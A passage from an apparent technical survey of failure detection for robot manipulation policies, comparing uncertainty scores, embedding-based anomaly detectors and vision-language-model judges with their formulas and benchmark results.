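$$\tfrac12 e^{-\rho}(v-v^*)^2+\tfrac12\rho$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity, $v^*$ is the target and $\rho$ is the logarithm of the predicted variance. A large $\rho$ makes errors cheaper but carries a cost of its own, so the network learns to predict how large its errors usually are. But it learns this from the training data, and *LM-X* does not claim that the result isolates epistemic uncertainty.

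The usual remedy is an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data. The models should agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. But training several large VLAs is expensive, and *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes ensembles as often impractical for them.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, reduce the cost by fine-tuning one pretrained policy twice, with the data in a different order each time. They start from a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, the average KL divergence between each model's distribution and the average distribution of the ensemble. The average KL divergence between pairs of models is an upper bound on this, and for flow matching they show that it depends only on the difference between the models' velocities. The resulting score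 is velocity-field disagreement (VFD):

$$s_{\text{VFD}}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{u_\ell}{1-u_\ell}\left\lVert v_i(A_i^{u_\ell},O)-v_j(A_i^{u_\ell},O)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

$M$ is the number of models, $N$ is the number of steps from noise to action, and $u_\ell=\ell/N$. The average is over different starting noise. VFD compares model $i$'s velocity at each step of generating a chunk with model $j$'s velocity at the same point. With ten steps, the weight rises from 0 at the first step to 1 halfway and 9 at the last, so disagreement counts most when the action is nearly complete.

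If both models have learned that −1 and +1 are equally good, their velocities match at every point, so VFD is 0 even though the samples have a variance of 1. Variance, entropy and accel cannot distinguish this spread across equally good actions from uncertainty.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested whether uncertainty at the start of a task predicts how often the policy fails at it. They measured this across the ten long LIBERO tasks with a rank correlation, where 1 means that success always falls as uncertainty rises. For SmolVLA, a small VLA with 550 million parameters, VFD scored 0.71 and ACE 0.31. The entropy and perplexity of its language tokens scored 0.10 and −0.04, but those tokens do not represent actions, because SmolVLA generates its movements by flow matching.

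The thresholds for failure detection came from 10 or 20 successful rollouts per task. VFD reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on Push-T, 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus and 0.73 on three real tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background. Its average of 0.72 was 8 percentage points above the best competitor, which detects unfamiliar observations, and 11 points above ACE. Enlarging the ensemble to four models raised the accuracy on the real tasks to 0.78.

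### Perturbing a single model

Adding small random changes to the weights of one model can imitate an ensemble without extra training. When Römer, Seeliger and colleagues did this instead of fine-tuning a second policy, and also reduced the number of comparisons, balanced accuracy on the real tasks fell only to 0.68. STAC and ACE, which also need no extra training, scored 14 to 25 points lower, close to chance or worse.

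Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, build their whole detector on such changes. They perturb a weight matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W^{(k)}=W+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,P^{(k)}\big(Q^{(k)}\big)^{\top}$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the matrix, and $\sigma$, set to 0.6, controls the strength of the change. $P$ and $Q$ are random matrices with 64 columns each, so the detector draws and stores far fewer numbers than if it changed every weight independently. It makes four perturbed copies of the policy and keeps them for the whole rollout. The original policy controls the robot.

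At each prediction the original and the four copies start from the same noise. The score is the variance of their actions, averaged over the $h$ steps of the chunk and the $d$ dimensions of each action:

$$s=\frac{1}{hd}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}_k\left[a_{i,j}^{(k)}\right]$$

Using the same noise for every copy removes most of the variation from ordinary sampling, but perhaps not all. If the noise lies close to the boundary between two good routes, a tiny difference in weights could send one copy left and another right. The score would then be high in a scene the policy handles well. VFD is less prone to this problem because it compares velocities at the same point rather than finished actions.

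Lee and Har tested π0.5 on 12 suites of LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered positions, surroundings and objects, running 500 rollouts per suite. Their detector had the highest average ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy of the five they compared. The table shows the ROC-AUC for three suites in which objects had moved. "Sampling" is the variance of five ordinary samples drawn with different noise but the same weights.

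| Suite | Policy success rate | ACE | Sampling | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 44% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Object | 21% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Goal | 33% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The comparison with sampling is the most informative because the two scores use the same formula and differ only in what is varied. Changing the weights helped a lot in the Object suite and very little in the Spatial suite. ACE did worse than plain variance in two of the three suites, but it had only five samples per prediction, compared with at least 30 in the FIPER experiments. Five samples can occupy at most five cells, which limits entropy to 2.3 bits per step, so this was a hard test for an entropy measure.

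### When every sample agrees on the wrong action

The main objection to all these scores is that if a policy has misinterpreted the task, its samples may agree closely on the wrong action. Rao and colleagues give an example from a simulated kitchen, in which the policy had to turn off a burner but turned on a different one, and accel stayed low. They accept that neither accel nor resampling is likely to catch such a mistake, because it occurs when the VLM interprets the instruction, and the part that generates movement then carries out the wrong plan without ambiguity.

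Accel also missed failures in tasks that need precision, such as pressing a small microwave button, where an error too small to stand out from the usual variation can cause failure. Rao and colleagues argue that many of Accel's false alarms occurred when the policy had stalled or dropped something but later recovered, so the run was labeled a success based only on its final outcome.

Lee and Har address misunderstanding by perturbing the VLM inside π0.5 rather than the part that generates actions. If the model's interpretation of the scene or instruction has little support in its training, a small change to the VLM may change both the interpretation and the action. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues offer some evidence that comparing models can reveal problems with language. They rewrote each LIBERO instruction in five versions, each further from the original, and VFD tracked the resulting fall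 in success more consistently than the other scores did.

Neither reply fully answers the objection, since models built from the same pretrained policy and the same demonstrations can make the same mistake. Lee and Har cite evidence that VLAs sometimes ignore the instruction and repeat a memorised movement. A firmly memorised movement may well persist after small changes to the weights, and then the copies would all produce it. This could partly explain why their detector reached only 0.64 in the Object suite, where the policy failed in 79% of rollouts.

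## Unfamiliar observations in the policy's own embeddings

Even when a policy's sampled actions are all similar but wrong, its embedding of the scene may be unlike any from its training data. A detector can measure this directly by recording embeddings from successful runs and scoring each new embedding by how much it differs from them.

The policy computes an embedding before generating actions from it, so an unfamiliar embedding can appear before the actions become erratic. An embedding score needs only one observation, whereas STAC needs two predictions and ACC needs the plan to keep changing. It can also catch a policy that is consistently wrong. Seligmann and colleagues found that their score tended to detect more failures than ACC in tasks where the policy endlessly retried the same action or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene.

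Embeddings are also more relevant to failure than raw images. A new tablecloth changes thousands of pixels, but a policy that has learned to ignore tablecloths may represent the scene almost as before. The policy's actions depend on the observation only through the embedding, so a change that leaves the embedding the same cannot affect them. Römer and colleagues argue that anomalies in the embedding indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observation. But a policy may still cope well with an unfamiliar embedding.

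### Distance to the nearest known cluster

PCA-kmeans, the simplest of these scores, compares a new embedding with groups of known ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, adapted it from a detector that Liu and colleagues designed for fleets of robots. It works as follows:

1. The policy's image encoder turns every observation in the training data into an embedding.
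2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these embeddings vary most and discards the rest.
3. K-means clustering sorts the shortened embeddings into 64 groups and computes the centre of each.
4. During a rollout, the detector shortens each new embedding in the same way and measures its distance to the nearest centre.

If $e$ is the new embedding, $P$ the shortening step and $c_k$ the centre of group $k$, the score is

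$$s_{\text{PCA}} = \min_{k} \lVert P(e) - c_k \rVert$$

The method takes little compute and doesn't require training a new network. But it measures distance the same way in every group and every direction. A distance of 2 may be ordinary in a widely spread group and very unusual in a tight one, yet it gets the same score in both.

### Distance relative to the usual spread

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring distance relative to how much the known embeddings vary in each direction. For an embedding $e$, with $\mu$ the average of the known embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, the squared distance is

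$$d^2 = (e-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e-\mu)$$

In a two-dimensional example, both features average 0 and have a variance of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. For an embedding $(x, y)$ the formula then becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - 1.6\,xy}{0.36}$$

The embeddings $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are the same Euclidean distance from the average, but the first scores 1.1 because it follows the usual pattern, while the second scores 10 because it breaks that pattern. A detector that checked each feature separately would miss the second embedding, since neither of its features is unusual alone.

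Seligmann and colleagues use this distance in last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), the other half of their detector VLA-FAIL. LLMD takes its features from just before the final layer of a VLA, which turns them into actions. At that point, the network holds a separate feature vector, or token, for each action in the chunk. LLMD computes the average $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ separately for each position $i$ in the chunk, using the data on which the VLA was fine-tuned. Its score is the largest of the distances:

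$$s_{\text{LLMD}} = \max_i\; (f_i - \mu_i)^\top (\Sigma_i + \lambda I)^{-1} (f_i - \mu_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the current feature vector at position $i$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix inversion stable.

Pooling all positions would hide some anomalies. Suppose a feature is usually close to 0 for the first action and close to 10 for the last, with a variance of 1 at each position. Pooled over these two positions, its average is 5 and its variance is 26. A value of 5 for the first action then scores 0, as if it were typical, but it scores 25 when compared only with other first actions. In a real kitchen task with X-VLA, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.67 with pooled statistics to 1.00 with separate ones.

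In a flow-matching policy, the network that generates actions takes both the observation and a noisy action as input, so its last-layer features change with the noise even when the scene does not. LLMD avoids this by drawing one noise vector in advance and using it for every observation, both when it computes the statistics and during rollouts. It takes the features from the first step of generation, where the action input is pure noise whatever the scene, so the same vector is always a plausible input. This requires one extra pass through the network, which can run in parallel with generating the actions.

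The choice of noise vector can still affect the results. In the kitchen task with π0.5, the 95% confidence interval over three random seeds ran from 0.41 to 0.82. LLMD also requires the fine-tuning data, which a VLA's developer may not have released.

On LIBERO-Plus, LLMD was less accurate than ACC for both VLAs. Its average area was 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π0.5, each about 0.1 lower than ACC's. Seligmann and colleagues say that LLMD compensates by detecting failures earlier. Their measure of delay, where lower is better, combines precision with detection time and counts a missed failure as detected only at the end. On this measure, LLMD did better than ACC for X-VLA (0.20 against 0.27) but worse for π0.5 (0.52 against 0.46).

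### Predicting the output of a random network

A single average and covariance describe a cloud of points shaped like a stretched ball. The embeddings from a long task, in which the robot reaches, grasps and carries, may well form a more complicated shape. Random network distillation (RND), which researchers first used to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, does not require the embeddings to have a particular shape.

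RND uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for the same input. The predictor network learns to reproduce that output on familiar data. Römer and colleagues apply both to the policy's embeddings in RND-OE, the observation-based half of FIPER:

$$s_{\text{RND}}(O) = \lVert f_\theta(h(O)) - g(h(O)) \rVert$$

Here $h$ is the policy's own observation encoder, which stays frozen, $g$ is the random target and $f_\theta$ is the predictor.

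For example, suppose an embedding is a single number, the target computes its square, and the predictor can learn only a straight line. If the familiar embeddings lie evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $x - \tfrac16$, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. For an unfamiliar embedding of 3, the target outputs 9 and the line gives about 2.8, so the score is 6.2. A real predictor is far more flexible, but it also has no data on what the target does outside the familiar range.

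However, the error is not guaranteed to be large on unfamiliar data, because the predictor may happen to extrapolate well and make a novel scene look familiar. A predictor that is too small would make errors everywhere, including on familiar data, so Römer and colleagues give the predictor six layers and the target only four to let it match the target closely on familiar data.

RND-OE reuses the policy's encoder, so it does not have to learn to interpret images and needs only a small dataset. It was trained on 50 successful rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on real robots, and it does not need the demonstrations used to train the policy. Like ACE, it sums the scores of recent predictions.

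### Turning an observation into noise

logpZO, which Xu and colleagues introduced, uses flow matching to judge how likely an observation is. Its input $O$ combines image features from the policy's encoder with the state of the robot. Its network trains in the same way as a flow-matching policy but in the opposite direction, from the observation to Gaussian noise $Z$:

$$O^u = (1-u)\,O + uZ, \qquad f_\theta(O^u, u) \approx Z - O$$

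Here $u$ runs from 0 (all observation) to 1 (all noise). At run time the detector starts from the new observation, follows the learned direction to an estimate $\hat Z$ of the noise, and uses its squared length as the score:

$$\hat Z = O + f_\theta(O, 0), \qquad s_{\text{logpZO}} = \lVert \hat Z \rVert^2$$

The flow should turn a familiar observation into ordinary Gaussian noise. The density of such noise is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert \hat Z\rVert^2/2)$, so a longer vector is less likely. Xu and colleagues also tested logpO, which computes the likelihood of the observation itself. Unlike logpZO, it requires adding up how much the flow expands or compresses space along the whole path, which is hard to estimate when the observation has hundreds of dimensions.

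The one-step formula in the paper's appendix is simpler than this reasoning suggests. At $u=0$ the network's input is the pure observation, which contains no information about the noise vector paired with it. The best estimate of $Z$ is therefore the average of all noise vectors, which is 0, and the best output is $-O$. A perfectly trained network would give $\hat Z = 0$ for every familiar observation. An actual Gaussian sample would be much longer. In the simulated Square task, an observation has 274 numbers, so a Gaussian sample of the same size has an average squared length of 274.

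In practice, the one-step score measures how far the network's output is from $-O$. If a familiar observation is 2, the network has learned to output −2, and the score is 0. If an unfamiliar observation is 5 and the network outputs only −3, then $\hat Z$ is 5 − 3 = 2 and the score is 4. The score is very close to RND, but with a known target function instead of a random one. The Gaussian interpretation would fit better if the detector followed the flow in many small steps.

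### Nine scores in simulation

Xu and colleagues tested logpZO within a framework called FAIL-Detect, which learns a score from successful data only and combines it with a threshold that varies over the rollout. Their main simulated comparison used flow-matching policies on four tasks from Robomimic, a robot manipulation benchmark. In Square, the robot puts a square nut on a peg, and in Can, it moves a drink can to a smaller bin. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. In Toolhang, the most delicate task, the robot assembles a frame.

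Each policy ran 1,000 times under normal conditions and 2,000 times with a camera bump, which moved the external camera up by 10 cm partway through the run. The bump lowered the success rate from 85% to 63% in Transport, from 98% to 84% in Can and from 77% to 53% in Toolhang. Successful rollouts under normal conditions set the thresholds for both settings.

Five of the nine scores were PCA-kmeans, STAC, logpO, logpZO and a version of RND that takes both the observation and the planned actions as input. Two others are trained to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, one measures how sharply the flow from observation to noise bends, and one measures how smooth the planned movement is.

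The paper's 16 cases come from only eight test settings, each scored by both balanced accuracy and weighted accuracy. Weighted accuracy gives more weight to detecting failures when failures are rare and to avoiding false alarms when successes are rare.

| Score | Among the best three | Best |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 of 16 |
| RND | 10 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| STAC | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
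| PCA-kmeans | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The paper reports 9 outright wins for logpZO in a caption and 10 in the text. If there were no ties, 10 would mean that these scores account for all 16 cases, while 9 would leave one for another score. Either way, logpZO won more often than any other score, but its lead in top-three places is small.

Xu and colleagues also report that taking the best score in each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 76%. This is optimistic because the best scores were picked after the results were known, while anyone deploying a detector has to choose a score beforehand. For example, if one score reaches 80% on the first task and 60% on the second, and another does the reverse, each averages 70%, but taking the better one on each task gives 80%. The 76% is therefore an upper limit on the average of any single score in the comparison.

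Some individual results are also less certain than the number of rollouts suggests. The Can policy succeeded in 98% of its 1,000 normal rollouts, which leaves only about 20 failures for measuring the true positive rate.

STAC's results are also hard to compare with the others because it kept its original constant threshold. When Xu and colleagues gave it a time-varying threshold, its weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76 in normal Square rollouts but fell in three of the eight settings. The comparison therefore supports learned scores within FAIL-Detect, but it does not show that observations are always more informative than actions.

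The experiments of Römer and colleagues give a different ranking. The table shows balanced accuracy on their three simulated tasks and the average over all five tasks, two of which use real robots. The last column gives the average detection time as a share of the longest allowed rollout. The table includes ACE for comparison.

| Score | Sorting | Stacking | Push-T | Average of five tasks | First alarm |
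|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| RND-OE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| logpZO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| ACE | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

PCA-kmeans, the simplest score, performed best of these on the block-stacking task. But it also raised alarms in 76% of successful rollouts, so its early alarms are mostly indiscriminate. In Push-T, RND-OE raised its first alarm after only 2% of the allowed time, but its balanced accuracy was barely above guessing, so that early alarm is weak evidence too. On average, RND-OE also warned earlier than logpZO at almost the same accuracy, which is better evidence that an embedding score can give early warning.

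The choice of features probably matters more than the choice of distance. When Seligmann and colleagues applied RND, logpZO and the Mahalanobis distance to the same last-layer features in six real tasks, the average areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91 for X-VLA, and 0.73, 0.76 and 0.72 for π0.5. But when they ran RND on features from every step of π0.5's action generation, with random instead of fixed noise, the area fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

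### What the learned scores respond to

A high score shows that an observation is unusual, but not which part is unusual. The observation includes the robot's state as well as image features, and Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes track simple parts of that state, such as whether the gripper is open or closed, more closely than the image features. The gripper follows a regular pattern in successful runs, so its state may be easier to learn than hundreds of image features.

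This could explain some of logpZO's most convincing alarms. In Square, its score jumps when the nut slips out of the gripper, and in Transport it jumps when the hammer slips during the handover. Xu and colleagues take these jumps as a sign that the score captures meaningful events, and they do make the alarms easier to interpret. But the score jumps only once the mistake is happening, and a direct check on the gripper might detect some of the same events without a learned model. A score that mainly follows the gripper would also be less useful when the nut ends up tilted on the peg, another failure that Xu and colleagues observed, because the gripper may open and close as usual.

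A later test offers some indirect support for this concern. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with three kinds of anomaly in simulated LIBERO tasks. FAIL-Detect reached a ROC-AUC of 0.79 when the gripper stayed open instead of grasping, 0.67 when the object slipped out, and 0.66 when the robot moved towards the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. It did best on the anomaly that directly changes the gripper's state, which fits Xu and colleagues' observation, though other differences between the anomalies could also explain the result.

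RC-NF, the detector that Zhou and colleagues propose, watches objects instead of the policy's embeddings. A separate vision model, SAM2, outlines the relevant objects in the video, and the detector samples points within each outline. It then judges whether the movement of these points fits the state of the robot and the task. For this it uses a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns complicated data into Gaussian noise and supplies an exact probability density. If $x$ is the recent movement of the points and $c$ the robot's state and task, the score is

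$$-\log p(x \mid c) = \tfrac12 \lVert z - \mu_{\text{task}} \rVert^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_{i,c}}{\partial y_{i-1}}\right| + \text{const}$$

Here $z$ is the resulting noise, and $\mu_{\text{task}}$ is a centre assigned to the task. The sum, which logpZO leaves out, accounts for how much each of the $K$ steps $f_{i,c}$ stretches or compresses its input $y_{i-1}$.

RC-NF trains only on successful demonstrations, 50 for each task. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 when the gripper stayed open, and Zhou and colleagues report that its average across all anomalies was about 8% higher than the best competitor's. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Zhou and colleagues label everything after an anomaly begins as abnormal, rather than labeling whole rollouts as successes or failures. RC-NF's performance is also limited by the quality of the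 object outlines it receives from an additional vision system, which a policy's own embeddings do not require.

### Unfamiliar changes between familiar images

A detector that scores one observation at a time can miss failures that never produce a strange image. For example, a needle slowly sliding out of a gripper may look normal in every frame, although it should not be moving relative to the gripper. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore score whether what happened fits what came before.

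Their detector, FoMo-FD, starts with image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that the surgical policy also uses, and compresses them. A flow-matching model learns from successful demonstrations how the scene usually looks four steps later, given the four preceding images and the robot's commanded actions. During a rollout, the detector waits for the actual outcome $z_t$ and runs the flow backwards from it to noise. The score is the squared length of that noise:

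$$r_t = \lVert \hat\varepsilon(z_t, c) \rVert^2$$

The context $c$ contains the earlier images and the actions. The calculation resembles logpZO, but the same image can get different scores depending on the movement before it.

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts from two simulated and two real tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back artificial tissue. With a camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD detected 95.6% of failures, compared with 61.9% for logpZO and 42.2% for an RND score. All three methods raised false alarms on 2.5% of successful rollouts. When the arm drifted sideways in a task of placing a ring over a post, FoMo-FD detected all 20 failures and logpZO detected none. When simulated blood covered the view, which makes each image look strange, both detected every failure.

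The detector keeps most of this advantage without knowing the robot's commands, still catching 83.4% of failures with false alarms on 3.8% of successes. The scoring method matters more. Using the same flow model to predict a single outcome, and scoring by its distance from the actual outcome, caught only 19.7% of failures. Huang and colleagues suggest that this simpler score may penalise normal variation, since several outcomes can be acceptable after the same movement.

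The 95.6% detection rate also reflects how the test was built. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by displacing objects or altering the robot's movements. FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of those and 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. With a fixed camera view of the workspace, it detected only 46.2% of failures, about the same as logpZO.

Unlike scoring single observations, scoring change can miss a scene that is unfamiliar from the start of the run, because each new image may follow normally from the earlier ones. When the needle started in an unusual position, FoMo-FD detected 3 of 20 failures through the fixed camera, while logpZO, which scores single observations, detected 19.

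## Vision-language models as judges of progress

Whether a rollout fails depends on the scene at its end, but the detectors covered so far infer failure from the policy's plans, its embeddings or how objects usually move. Agia and colleagues argue that some failures call for a monitor that is given the robot's goal and can check whether the robot is making progress toward it. When the policy turned on the wrong burner, for example, anyone who had read the instruction could have seen the mistake.

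A VLM is suited to judging a robot's progress because it has learned what many everyday tasks look like and does not need sampled actions or embeddings from the policy.

### How Sentinel questions a VLM

Sentinel runs a VLM alongside STAC. In the Close Box task the procedure is as follows:

1. A camera records about one frame per second, and the monitor sends the VLM the frames from the start of the rollout up to the present.
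2. A written prompt explains the VLM's role, describes the task in detail, and gives the elapsed time and the time limit, such as 12 of 24 seconds.
3. The VLM writes its own questions about how the robot and the objects have moved, answers them, and compares the progress so far with the time left.
4. It ends with a verdict, "ok" or "failure". The prompt tells it to choose "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time.

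The VLM is given the elapsed time because a half-finished task can look the same as a failed one. A robot that has closed one lid of a box may be on schedule after 8 seconds, but after 23 seconds it has almost certainly failed. Agia and colleagues also found that the VLM described the video more accurately when it wrote its own questions than when they gave it a list.

Sentinel queried the VLM twice per rollout. The VLM directly judges whether the policy is failing, so this half of Sentinel needs no calibration runs, but it also has no threshold to raise if it gives too many false alarms.

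### Results with the models of 2024

Agia and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on recorded rollouts rather than a moving robot. Given only the latest image, GPT-4o classified every Close Box rollout as a failure, including the successful ones. Without an earlier image of the open lids, it could not recognize that they were now closed, so it classified the rollout as a failure once time had run out.

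Given the video, GPT-4o detected 77% of failures and raised no alarm on 91% of successes. The table compares the three models on video. The Close Box rollouts here contain mostly erratic failures, and the Cover Object rollouts contain mostly task progression failures.

| Model | Close Box, true positives | Close Box, true negatives | Cover Object, true positives | Cover Object, true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
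| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

No model did well on both tasks. GPT-4o was the best on Close Box but raised a false alarm on 95% of successful Cover Object rollouts. Claude was the best on Cover Object and worse than guessing on Close Box. Agia and colleagues suggest that the Close Box videos, at 20 to 30 frames, may have been too long for some models, or that the simulator's images resembled one model's training data more than another's.

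Sentinel uses GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude for Cover Object. Agia and colleagues seem to have chosen these models using the same rollouts they used for scoring, so the combined results probably overstate Sentinel's performance slightly. Someone with a new task could run a model on a few successful rollouts to rule it out if it raises too many false alarms, as GPT-4o does on Cover Object, but that test would not show how many failures the model misses.

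Video mattered much less in Cover Object. With a single image, Claude still detected 71% of failures and raised no alarm on 82% of successes. This is probably because the last frame shows directly whether the cloth covers the object, whereas a closed box is hard to recognise without the earlier frames.

For Cover Object, Agia and colleagues also took a majority vote over the answers to three prompts: the standard prompt, one that added a video of a successful rollout, and one that added images of the finished task. Individually, the prompts were 82%, 85% and 86% accurate, and the vote was 90% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been about 93% accurate, so the prompts tended to err on some of the same rollouts.

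### VLMs trained on failures

Instead of adjusting the prompt, researchers can train the VLM on failures. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, generated the failures in simulation. Their program FailGen takes a successful demonstration from RLBench, a simulator that describes each task as a series of keyframes, or poses the robot must reach, and spoils it in one of seven ways:

- the gripper never closes on the object
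- the grip loosens on the way
- the gripper reaches the wrong position
- the gripper turns by the wrong angle
- the gripper does not turn at all
- the steps happen in the wrong order, for example moving a cube to a drawer before opening it
- the robot handles the wrong object

Because FailGen makes each change itself, it can also generate the correct explanation. It produced 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks, which Duan and colleagues used to fine-tune LLaVA-v1.5, an open VLM with 13 billion parameters. To help the model keep its general abilities, they also trained it on 665,000 general conversations about images and 100,000 object-location examples.

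AHA receives a single image containing a grid of frames, with a row for each camera and a column for each keyframe. Keyframes the robot has not reached yet are blank. The model outputs whether the current step of the task has succeeded and, if not, why.

The main tests used recorded images from ten RLBench tasks that were not in the training data, four tasks in a different simulator (ManiSkill), and seven tasks on a real robot arm. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers. "Five examples" means the prompt contained five worked examples.

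| Model | New RLBench tasks | ManiSkill | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| AHA-13B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

AHA scored highest in all three tests, but GPT-4o nearly matched it on ManiSkill with five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. On the real robot, AHA was right only 64% of the time.

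These scores are also hard to interpret as detection rates. The original LLaVA model got none of the real-robot questions right, although random guessing on a balanced set would score about 50%. Either the examples were almost all failures, or the model often gave no usable answer. FailGen is designed to produce failures, and none of the paper's four metrics measures false alarms. If the test sets contain few successes, a model that always answered "no" would score close to 100%, and AHA's perfect score on ManiSkill would be little evidence of how it handles successful runs.

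AHA's advantage over GPT-4o in explaining failures depends on the measure. On the new RLBench tasks, AHA's explanations shared far more wording with the reference answers than GPT-4o's did (0.45 against 0.25 on a common measure of overlap). When another language model compared the explanations with the references for meaning, GPT-4o scored slightly higher (0.78 against 0.77). AHA was trained on answers written from the same templates as the references, which may explain much of its lead in shared wording.

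Duan and colleagues also used AHA during simulated runs, in a system that checks each step before moving on to the next. Replacing OpenAI's earlier GPT-4V with AHA raised task success by an average of 5% over four tasks with 25 episodes each. If the 5% means percentage points, the gain is five successes in 100 episodes, which could easily be chance.

According to *Fail-RAG* (2026), ViFailback later extended this approach by adding visual symbols that guide the robot's recovery. *Fail-RAG* criticizes fine-tuning for requiring recordings of failures and a lot of computing power, since these models can have several billion parameters. It proposes retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant material and supplies it to the model along with the question.

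### Progress as a number

A model can also output a number for each frame, such as the share of the task completed or a reward. For example, if successful runs of a 20-second task reach a progress of 0.5 by the tenth second, a run still at 0.2 after 15 seconds would justify an alarm. A sudden fall from 0.6 to 0.3 might mean that the robot has dropped something. Seligmann and colleagues note that reward models built on VLMs can infer failure from images in this way. Agia and colleagues considered setting a threshold on predicted rewards, but cite evidence that VLMs need further fine-tuning to estimate rewards reliably.

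In *CycleVLA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) train the policy itself to predict its progress. They use a language model to divide each demonstration into subtasks, such as reaching, grasping and lifting, with changes in the gripper marking most of the boundaries. They then fine-tune a VLA to output a stop signal and a progress value with every action. The stop signal marks the end of a subtask, and progress is the share of the subtask's time steps that have passed, in bins of 0.1. At step 28 of a 40-step subtask, for example, progress is 0.7.

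This number measures how far the robot has moved through a subtask, not whether the subtask is succeeding. The demonstrations contain no failures, so a policy that has closed its gripper on air and continues the usual motion might still predict a progress of 0.9. CycleVLA therefore needs a separate judge. When predicted progress passes a threshold, it gives an off-the-shelf VLM the views from a fixed camera and the robot's wrist, the current subtask, and the full list of subtasks. The VLM reasons step by step and decides whether to continue or go back.

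To go back, the robot reverses its recorded movements to the start of an earlier subtask. Any object that fell stays where it fell, so the policy has to adapt to a new observation of the scene. For the new attempt, CycleVLA samples several action chunks and chooses the one with the smallest average distance to the others.

The CycleVLA experiments used the VLM during the run, unlike the main tests of AHA and Sentinel's VLM. On LIBERO-Plus, CycleVLA raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 65% to 86%, and that of a diffusion version of OpenVLA from 65% to 73%. On three real-robot tasks, it succeeded in 91% of attempts. Ma and colleagues interfered during some runs, for example by moving the target object and putting a different one in its place. CycleVLA corrected about 80% of the resulting failures.

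These figures measure the whole system, not the VLM's accuracy. The 80% suggests the VLM noticed most of the deliberate disturbances, though the policy may have recovered from some without help. The LIBERO-Plus gains also depend on the extra training, the retries and the choice among several samples. One of the largest gains for π0.5, from 66% to 97%, came on tasks with reworded instructions. CycleVLA has a VLM turn each instruction into a list of simple subtasks before the robot moves, which may well have solved much of the rewording problem before any failure could occur.

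Seligmann and colleagues mention FailSafe alongside CycleVLA as another system that uses the reasoning of a VLM to detect failing rollouts.

### Asking the VLM only about anomalies

CycleVLA queries the VLM at particular points in the task, but a detector can instead query it whenever something looks unusual. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) introduces FIDeL, which first compares each image with successful demonstrations. If the image looks abnormal, a VLM judges whether the anomaly matters. This check is meant to dismiss harmless changes, such as someone walking past in the background, while keeping alarms for a spilled cup or a dropped soldering iron.

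The first stage divides each image into patches and turns every patch into features with a standard vision network. From the demonstrations it stores the average and spread of each feature, for every patch and time step. It then looks for the cheapest way to match the patches of the current image with the stored ones:

$$D = \min_t\ \min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{p,\,p^*} \gamma_{p,p^*}\; c_t(p,p^*)$$

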